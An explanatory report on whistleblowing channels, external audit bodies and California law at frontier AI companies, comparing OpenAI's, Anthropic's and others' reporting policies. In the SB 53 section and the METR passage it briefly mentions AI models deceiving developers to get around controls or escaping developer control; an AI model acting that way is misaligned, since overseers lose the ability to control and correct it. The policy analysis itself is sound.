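# Whistleblowing channels and external audit escalation at frontier AI companies

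## What are whistleblowing channels and external audits at a frontier AI company?

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through work. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees see test results, security lapses and release decisions before anyone outside does, and some of these never become public. The European Commission's *Whistleblower (Directive 2019/1937)* says that whistleblowers in general are often the first to know about a threat to the public interest.

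A whistleblowing channel is a way to get a whistleblower's report to someone who can act on it. An external audit is an examination of the company by an outside body. A report may require an external audit when it concerns the people who run the company's own channels, or when nobody inside is independent enough to investigate it.

Scholars define whistleblowing differently. A textbook definition in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing* covers reports of serious moral or legal wrongdoing, but only when people report to someone they have no authority to contact. This excludes an employee who calls the company hotline, whom the broader definitions used in most statutes and company policies would include.

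### Where a report can go

An employee can make a report to the company, to a public authority or to the public. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum protections for whistleblowers in the member states, calls these "internal reporting", "external reporting" and "public disclosure". External reports go to a competent authority, a national body that the state has designated to receive them.

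A whistleblower may report internally to a manager, the personnel department, the compliance team (the staff who check that the company follows the law and its own rules) or an anonymous hotline. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) lists the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the California Attorney General among the outside authorities staff can contact, and tells staff they need not notify the company first.

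"External" has a narrower meaning in the directive than in everyday use. An employee who takes an allegation in confidence to an organisation that tests AI models seems to fall outside all three definitions, because the organisation is neither part of the company nor a competent authority, and the allegation is not made public. The exception would be if the company had hired the organisation to run its internal channel, which the directive permits.

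Whistleblowers often report to more than one recipient. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, without selecting for any link to AI. Half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, as did over 80% of the last reports. This shift toward external reporting matches earlier research, but the percentages deserve little weight because the sample includes only well-known cases in which the whistleblower was heard, and omits cases such as those where a manager quietly fixed the problem.

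### Misconduct allegations and safety concerns

A misconduct allegation is a claim that someone broke a law, a regulation or a company policy. For example, an employee might report that a colleague bypassed access controls and copied restricted model files to a personal laptop. Because a rule prohibits this, an investigator can find out whether the colleague broke it.

A safety concern is a claim that a model, or a decision about one, could cause harm, whether or not anyone broke a rule. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical company whose internal test shows that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and execute cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think attackers can easily bypass, and it misrepresents the test results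 in public. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that applies after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether the company's conduct would be illegal before then. Under the law of mid-2025, they doubted that an employee who warned a government agency would have any recourse if the company fired her.

The line between the two categories matters because companies themselves wrote many of the rules on dangerous models. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for which capabilities it tests its models for, what result counts as too dangerous, and what it will then do. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, 16 companies made a voluntary promise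 to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. By February 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had listed published frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may clearly create a risk without breaking any existing law. Whistleblower protections that cover only violations of law would not protect an employee who reports such a release. California has since narrowed this gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which places legal duties on the largest developers regarding their safety frameworks. OpenAI now tells staff that they can report breaches of that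 act, and potentially catastrophic safety issues, to the state Attorney General's hotline.

In practice, safety concerns and misconduct overlap. OpenAI's reporting policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it counts an intentional violation of company policy on the safe development of AI as misconduct. If a team skips a required test, the category depends on whether the team meant to skip it, which the employee who noticed often won't know. The category affects how the report is handled. A credible misconduct allegation goes to an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews people, while a safety concern gets a review that the policy expressly says is not a formal investigation.

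### The "Right to Warn" letter

The argument about unregulated risk reached a wide audience in 2024. In May, news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign broad non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, including Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, both formerly of OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

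It argues that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work. They have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. Until governments oversee these companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone except the company, which may be the one failing to act. It adds that ordinary whistleblower protection does not help, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

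The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
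- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

In the last demand, the signatories claimed the freedom to go public only while no adequate anonymous process exists. They accepted that staff should use such a process first once there is one.

The second demand is the most relevant to external audit. Its "independent organisation" is neither the company nor a regulator, and the letter does not name one or say who would choose it, pay for it or act on its findings. OpenAI told Computer Weekly that its staff already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and safety leaders. It also stressed the need to keep confidential technology away from malicious actors. In announcing its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) dated the hotline to April 2024, two months before the letter. But the policy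 now describes hotline reports as going to the company's own compliance team, so the hotline alone meets only part of what the signatories wanted.

Bullock and Arnold favour stronger protection for whistleblowers but accept that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. They prefer to protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers made to officials or inside the company, and they concede that speculative fears and disclosures to the press would probably go unprotected. Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, so its testimony about working conditions comes mostly from one company, though its legal argument applies to the whole industry.

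One later result was a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, started by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, with more than 35 signatories. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI rated OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's. This rating is based on the written policy and is little evidence of how the channel performs.

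### Boards and their committees

The board of directors oversees a company's managers. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Directors get most of their information about the company from managers, which is one reason to give employees a direct way to reach the board.

Boards leave detailed work to committees. An audit committee is the group of directors that oversees the accounts, the auditors and, often, serious complaints. OpenAI says that it may notify its audit committee of a misconduct report, depending on how serious the allegations are. A safety concern may go instead to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Neither route is guaranteed, so someone below the board decides which reports reach it. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the Safety and Security Committee's authority could extend to halting a product release. According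 to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware requires OpenAI's directors to set aside stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.

### Four bodies that people call auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. People in AI often use the word much more loosely, and at least four different bodies are called auditors. METR had to correct this usage in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which said that nobody should consider METR to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that its work on those models had been informal pilots.

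A *financial auditor* is an accounting firm that examines whether a company's financial statements are fair. It tests accounts and the controls behind them, but it has no mandate to judge whether a model is safe.

*Internal audit* is a unit inside the company that checks whether the company's controls work. It can look at anything the board puts in the audit plan, from expense claims to access rights on model files. Its members are employees, or contractors who do the same job.

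An *outside evaluator* examines a company's AI models or safety practices. METR is the best-known example. Much of this work is testing a model's capabilities before release, but evaluators increasingly examine companies as well. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot study, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, of the risk that AI agents working inside frontier AI developers might escape control.

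A *law firm* may investigate a single matter for a client. It interviews witnesses, reads documents and gives the client its findings and legal advice. Unlike an auditor in the strict sense, it starts from an allegation.

The usual arrangements for appointment, payment and reporting differ as follows.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays it | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | At a US listed company, the audit committee; at a private company, usually the board or the owners | The company | Shareholders and the board, with problems going to the audit committee |
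| Internal audit | The company, usually with the audit committee approving the choice of its head | The company | The board, through the audit committee; a senior manager handles daily administration |
| Outside evaluator | No formal appointment in most cases: the company decides whom to let in | Varies: the company, donors or governments | The company, and the public as far as the contract allows |
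| Law firm | Management or its lawyers; the board or a special committee if managers are the subject | The company | Whoever hired it; the client normally decides who else sees the findings |

The company pays for most of this work, so payment alone does not show whether an examiner is independent. Who chooses the examiner and who controls the findings matter as much. Two law firms may conduct identical interviews, but if one reports to the general counsel and the other to a committee of outside directors, only the second can safely handle an allegation against the general counsel.

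Even in a mature profession like financial auditing, auditors can fail when they depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples. They also describe an "expectations gap" in which the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors claim much less. A reader who hears that an AI company "has been audited" could make the same mistake.

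Outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access to non-public systems. METR refuses payment from frontier AI companies for its evaluations, which Elizabeth Barnes of METR connects with its wish to stay independent, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from companies and cannot examine their non-public systems without permission. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that participation was voluntary, that evaluators relied on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and that most evaluations took place under confidential contracts. Developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. If a company shuts an evaluator out, the evaluator has no sanction comparable to a financial auditor's refusal to sign an obstructive client's accounts, which investors and lenders will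 notice.

For this reason Bommasani and colleagues separate contractors, whom they call second parties, from third parties, who have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Brundage and colleagues use "third party" more broadly, for independent bodies that see confidential material under agreed terms. The disagreement reflects a tradeoff, since an evaluator with no contract is free to publish but usually sees only what any customer sees. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist, though they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

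None of these bodies has a settled role as the independent recipient that the 2024 letter called for. Whether one of them should take that role depends first on how companies now handle allegations internally, what the law requires of that process, and how often it finds and fixes misconduct. It also depends on what an outside body could do with an allegation, and on how companies treat staff who talk to evaluators, which has been in dispute since OpenAI's dismissals in 2026. An investigator, inside or outside the company, then has to decide when one person's misconduct points to a fault in how the company makes and checks its decisions, and how to pursue that fault in a privately owned company whose systems few outsiders can understand.

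## How does an allegation reach an investigator inside the company?

Only two frontier AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published a policy on internal reporting, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic's policy covers only breaches of its safety framework, while OpenAI's covers all kinds of misconduct. OpenAI is therefore the only company whose published policy shows outsiders how a report is meant to be handled from start to finish.

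### A misconduct report at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer finds out that a colleague bypassed access controls and copied restricted model files to a personal laptop. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), she can tell her manager, HR, the Compliance or Legal team, or Global Security Investigations. She can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports in speech or writing. Some offices abroad have a grievance committee as well. Anyone who receives a report and can't resolve it should pass it to someone who can. The policy of 12 January 2026 then sets out these steps:

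1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within 2 business days.
2. After confirming that no conflict of interest exists, it assigns the report to a team. For a credible allegation that someone broke a law or policy, the lead is usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal, often working with HR.
3. The investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator, or another suitable team, tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
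5. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI also considers improvements to its policies and processes.
6. The reporter gets an update within 30 days of the first report, barring extenuating circumstances, and hears when the company has resolved the issue.
7. After some cases, including those about retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days later to ask whether she needs support or has suffered retaliation.

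The 30-day limit applies to the update. The investigation itself has no deadline.

OpenAI's current policy makes it optional to tell the board's audit committee about a serious allegation. The version it replaced, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), was firmer and described a process for escalating certain categories of concern directly to the committee. That process may still exist in an internal procedure, but staff can no longer read about it in the policy.

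In most other respects, the new version commits the company to more. The 2024 policy was three pages long, set no time limits and left feedback to the company's discretion. It also made the Legal team a main recipient of reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised this as a major conflict of interest, because the same lawyers would respond on the company's behalf. Compliance now runs the Integrity Line, tracks each concern and oversees the review, although Legal is still listed as a place to report.

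OpenAI's 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had filed an anonymous report. The 2026 revision dropped that sentence and instead assures staff that the company has no access to metadata that would identify them. This is little help to an employee who reports a test result that only four people saw, because the contents of the report could identify her. The general ban on retaliation still applies, but she would have to show that someone harmed her because of the report.

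### A safety concern at OpenAI

Now suppose the engineer isn't accusing anyone, but thinks a new model's safeguards are too weak for its planned release. OpenAI treats this as a safety concern. It prefers that she raise it in ordinary research, product or launch discussions, because judging such a concern takes a lot of context. If she is uncomfortable with that, or thinks the issue needs more attention, she can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line at any time.

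Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. They ask whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with sufficient information, which is a different question from whether the decision is safe. If the reviewers conclude that it is a business or policy decision and the appropriate people are involved, they can take no further action. Otherwise, they may take the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that none of this is "considered a formal investigation".

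The engineer is promised less on this track than she would be if she reported misconduct. The misconduct procedure includes a 2-day acknowledgement, a conflict check and a 30-day update, but for a safety concern Compliance promises only to tell her when the review has ended. Nobody promises to collect documents or interview witnesses. Nobody promises to decide whether a colleague broke a rule either, which matters if the safeguards are weak because someone hid a test result.

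In return, she doesn't have to accuse anyone or identify a broken rule. A reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention counts as good faith, and OpenAI promises her the same protection from retaliation as someone who reports fraud. People who understand the model will consider her point, perhaps soon enough to change the launch, whereas a finding of misconduct may come months too late. If the concern reaches the Safety and Security Committee, its directors may be able to stop the release.

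The revision also changed how OpenAI handles careless breaches of its safety rules. In 2024 OpenAI listed any violation of company policy on safe development as reportable misconduct, but referred concerns about business or policy choices back to the teams responsible for them. The 2026 list of misconduct includes any violation of law, but only intentional violations of AI safety policies. The new track is therefore better for an employee who thinks a lawful decision is dangerous, but one who reports that a team negligently skipped a required test may now get a review instead of an investigation. She could still argue that the negligence is misconduct, because the general definition still includes conduct that violates OpenAI policy. An employee who suspects that someone acted on purpose has good reason to say so in her report.

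### Contacts that OpenAI treats as misconduct

The same policy that invites reports also lists ways of communicating that staff should report as misconduct. OpenAI gives these examples, among others:

- under business records, using "non-approved communication channels";
- under security, creating or using alternative communication channels without authorisation, and exfiltrating internal information;
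- under confidential information, unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media;
- under theft, taking documents outside OpenAI's IT system, "unless protected by law".

An employee who uses a private messaging app to send an unpublished test result to a contact at an outside evaluator could fall under the first three headings at once. OpenAI's protection for reports to authorities doesn't cover a message to a private evaluator. Its appendix for the European Union says the law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, but those don't seem to cover such a message either.

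OpenAI has an obvious reason for such rules, because stealing model files would look much the same from the outside. The word "unauthorised" also allows for staff whose jobs include working with evaluators. But the policy doesn't identify who can authorise a contact, or how an employee can check whether a contact is allowed. Security and Security Legal are among the teams that investigate misconduct, so the people who investigate an employee's allegation may also investigate how she shared it.

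### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic published its "Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy" in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an employee who suspects a breach of the RSP can report it anonymously through NAVEX, a third-party reporting tool. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (then Jared Kaplan), the executive in charge of the RSP. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's President.

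This policy does not cover fraud, harassment or other misconduct. Anthropic said that other policies do, but it had not published them. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes two more internal routes for safety matters, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

AIWI read the policy as open to research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models, though it wanted to clarify the extent of this access. If so, an evaluator who finds a breach can report it to the company under the policy. OpenAI's definition of personnel, which includes anyone who provides services to the company, might cover a contracted evaluator too.

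Anthropic has since revised the policy, and the Future of Life Institute assessed version 3.3, dated 24 March 2026. The institute gave it no points for acknowledging reports within seven days, for giving feedback within three months or for appeals, so its assessment of Anthropic shows nothing comparable to OpenAI's timetable. It gave Anthropic full marks, and OpenAI 2 out of 10, for protecting staff who report that someone deceived outside evaluators, regulators or the public.

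Anthropic also writes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), so it decides what counts as a breach. The policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, after the date of the reporting policy that the institute scored. The institute's reviewers had already criticised version 3.0 for replacing a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. An employee worried about a model could once have reported a failure to pause as a breach, but with the same worry she might now have no breach to report.

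### Companies that publish less

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct, which covers contractors as well as employees, sets out where staff can raise concerns and forbids retaliation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the company had not explained why it kept the full policy private, but it did answer survey questions about the procedures and timing of its investigations and how it protects whistleblowers' identities.

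Meta's Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available only to the people it covers. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it is also writing protocols for reports about AI. These will cover breaches of its safety framework and serious dangers to public health or safety, and staff will be able to report anonymously. All these reports will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

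xAI said that it had a non-public policy when it answered the survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It has stated publicly that employees have protection when they take "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies, which would leave out a danger that is serious but a year away. Mistral reports a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel "for users", and it isn't clear whether that means employees, customers or both.

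The Future of Life Institute doesn't score Microsoft, but cites it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a company that is open about internal whistleblowing and publishes annual statistics. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out a campaign for AI companies to do the same. The campaign asks them at a minimum to publish their whistleblowing policies, which AIWI calls Level 1 transparency. Level 2 means publishing evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, how the company resolved them, and how many of the people who made them later left. By AIWI's count in December 2025, four of six major AI companies had not reached Level 1: Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral.

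Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, replied when Transformer asked whether they would publish. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### How outside groups rate the policies

AIWI compared OpenAI's 2026 policy with 13 recommendations it had made about the 2024 version. It found that OpenAI had wholly or partly met 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It credited OpenAI with giving Compliance a larger role, adding a separate category for safety concerns and setting new time limits. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before the recommendations arrived, so the changes are weak evidence that outside pressure worked.

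AIWI found these gaps:

- OpenAI gives no details that would show how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives.
- A reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee.
- The promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable beyond what statutes already require, because American technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss staff at will.
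- OpenAI doesn't rule out claiming legal privilege over records of an investigation, which could deprive a dismissed reporter of evidence.
- Only the appendix for the European Union requires the reporter's consent before OpenAI reveals her identity.

AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy omits several duties under California's new statute. The assessment was preliminary and based only on the document, so OpenAI may fulfil some of these duties without having written them down. AIWI campaigns on the subject, but outside specialists contributed to its review of the 2024 version. They included Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the work on ISO 37002, the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems.

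The Future of Life Institute scores companies on 29 items in five groups, each from 0 to 10, using that standard, the EU directive and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce. It works from public documents and companies' survey answers, and gives zero where it has no information. Its latest scores use evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Criteria | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
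|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels, access and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Investigation process | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and quality of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

These scores take account of OpenAI's policy of January 2026 and Anthropic's of March 2026, but predate version 3.4 of the RSP and any protocols Meta completes. In the previous round, before OpenAI's 2026 revision and the publication of Anthropic's policy, the Future of Life Institute gave Google 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. In the first round, the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) put OpenAI first with 3.56, gave Google DeepMind 1.54, and scored ISO 37002 at 8.35 as a benchmark.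 Google's score rose by more than three points in half a year without the company publishing a policy, which probably reflects its survey answers more than any reform.

The order of the top three means very little. The Future of Life Institute gives Google 10 on all four AI-specific items but 9 for the group, and correcting this would raise Google's score to about 5.8 and put it first. The institute gives OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI says its Integrity Line offers this. It gives OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI looked for one and did not find it. AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that placed Google in the bottom three.

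The low scores are more informative, especially for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose policies are public. No company earned a point for having an outside body audit and certify its reporting system, for publishing a measure of how well the system works, or for monitoring for retaliation for 12 months after a case closes. OpenAI's optional check comes after only 30 to 45 days.

A panel of experts also graded the companies' governance and found that conduct didn't always match policy. The panel marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left. The panel also cited OpenAI's dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as the reason, and the index includes no evidence that settles whether that was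 the real reason.

### Where a report can stall or return to the person accused

Some allegations never reach an investigator because nobody files them. AIWI's interviews and anonymous survey found that many people working at frontier AI companies didn't know or understand their employer's channels, and one respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about them. A former insider at an unnamed company said that managers automatically learned when someone took the training on internal reporting. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, an employee who took the training before reporting her manager would have alerted him.

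Concerns can stall with a manager at OpenAI too. OpenAI expects managers to escalate concerns promptly, but Compliance can't track a concern that never reaches it. A manager who wrongly believes he has dealt with the problem, or who caused it, may never escalate it. An employee can avoid this by going to Compliance or the Integrity Line first.

At the assignment stage, a report needs enough detail to be credible, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to pursue a vague one. Providing that detail is hardest for anonymous reporters, because the details that make an allegation credible often reveal who made it. The investigator can send follow-up questions through the Integrity Line, but they go unanswered if the reporter never logs in again.

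OpenAI also checks for conflicts of interest at this stage, but it does not specify who does this or where a report about the head of Compliance, the general counsel or the chief executive would go. An employee can choose an entry point that avoids the person she accuses, but every entry point the policy lists for all staff is part of management or run by it.

An allegation is most likely to return to the accused at the stage where the investigator and "the appropriate manager" agree on the outcome. For an engineer who copied files, that manager is presumably his own boss, who may depend on his work or have approved his access. For a vice-president, it may be the chief executive. If the chief executive is accused, no manager is senior enough, and OpenAI doesn't commit to giving the decision to the board.

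A safety concern can also come back to the people whose decisions it questions, because Compliance relies on subject-matter experts, and the people who know a model best are often those who built it or decided to release it. AIWI couldn't tell whether OpenAI's experts would come from inside or outside the company. Unless the company checks these experts for conflicts of interest, someone who made a decision could end up advising on whether they had enough information to make it.

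At Anthropic, reports go by default to the officer responsible for the RSP, and they go to the President, who is also an executive, only when they concern that officer. But an allegation that a team skipped a required test also implies that the officer failed to notice, and the reporter may not think to present it that way. Under Meta's planned protocols, the Chief AI Officer would receive reports about risks that arise in Meta's own AI work, so the protocols' value will depend largely on how independent the governance function is.

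Google may handle appeals and reports about senior executives better than other companies. The Future of Life Institute gave it full marks for having a separate channel for those reports, and it was the only company to earn any credit for appeals, with 5 out of 10. Those marks rest largely on survey answers about a policy that outsiders can't read. At OpenAI and Anthropic, an employee whose report stalls can try another internal contact or go to a public authority. Whether she can then enforce any protection depends mostly on the law.

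## What does the law require of these channels, and whom does it protect?

No US federal statute deals specifically with whistleblowers at AI companies. An American employee's protection therefore depends largely on which state she works in, and in California it also depends on her job. Some laws protect her only if she reports a violation, while others also protect her if she reports a danger that isn't illegal.

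### Whom and what California's SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which regulates safety frameworks and public statements about risk, and added a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. The chapter applies to developers that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

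SB 53 protects a "covered employee", which it defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include:

- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it leads to death, injury or property damage;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

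Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities or guards their weights should therefore qualify. A product engineer or finance analyst who sees the same alarming test result probably doesn't. Contractors don't qualify either. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors from the bill among its amendments.

A covered employee may report a violation of the transparency act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. In the second case, nobody needs to have broken a law. But the risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

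- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, cyberattacks cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below California's threshold. If a human attacker directed the model throughout, the company could also argue that the attack had meaningful human oversight. An employee who reported the danger might have no protection under SB 53 unless she could show that the attacks threatened many lives and that the model would act largely on its own.

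The company in that example also misrepresented its test results, which could give her another basis for a report. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their safety frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The law protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. A developer may not retaliate against her for reporting, or use a policy or contract to prevent it. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must report critical safety incidents there and the public may.

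### The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires

Large developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting these matters anonymously. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and what it has done in response. In its written policy, OpenAI does not promise regular updates on safety concerns.

The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This removes the discretion that OpenAI's own policy leaves to people below the board. But if an employee reports a planned release just after a quarterly update, the directors might not hear about it for three months, and the model may be public by then.

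SB 53's duty to share reports with officers and directors does not apply to an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. But the law does not explicitly prohibit the company from telling the accused. It also does not require an independent investigator, so a chief executive's own subordinates could investigate him. The exception also depends on the report's wording. If an employee writes only that a release is dangerous, without alleging wrongdoing, the company must share her report with the executive who approved the release.

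The channel and the rule against retaliation also set different standards. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but the rule protects her only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. An honest report with little evidence could therefore qualify for the channel but leave her unprotected from retaliation. A company might also argue that a compliance officer who does not work on safety incidents is not "another covered employee", so reports to that officer are not protected. This argument would probably fail, because SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally.

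An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. The court can award her attorney's fees. It can also grant a temporary order against the company while the case continues, but before doing so it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal.

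SB 53 also allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. These penalties apply to violations such as false statements and breaches of a safety framework, but not to a failure to provide the anonymous channel. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the act but calls it a step forward because it protects internal reports and requires companies to post notices of employees' rights.

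From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. The summary will not show how companies handle reports that stay internal.

### California's general whistleblower statute

Employees whom SB 53 does not cover can rely on the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), which covers every industry. It protects reports to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, as well as testimony to a public body holding an inquiry. An employer who retaliates may owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other remedies. The burden of proof is much the same as under SB 53. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), an employment-law guide, explains that since a 2022 California Supreme Court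 decision, an employee can establish an initial case by showing that retaliation was a contributing factor in her dismissal.

Section 1102.5 covers only violations of statutes, rules and regulations, so it does not cover a danger that breaks no law. An employee who is wrong about a violation is still covered if she has reasonable cause to believe it occurred.

SB 53 has made the older protection in section 1102.5 more useful, because a large developer that breaches its own safety framework now violates a state statute. If a team skips a test that the framework requires, a product engineer can report it under section 1102.5 even though she is not a covered employee under SB 53. A company can narrow this protection by weakening its framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

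Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has no such exception, so a safety tester who gives unpublished results to the Attorney General has a stronger position than a product engineer who does the same. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 helps both by giving immunity from trade secret claims to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

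### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with no whistleblower provision. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state Attorney General. The amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 removed that section.

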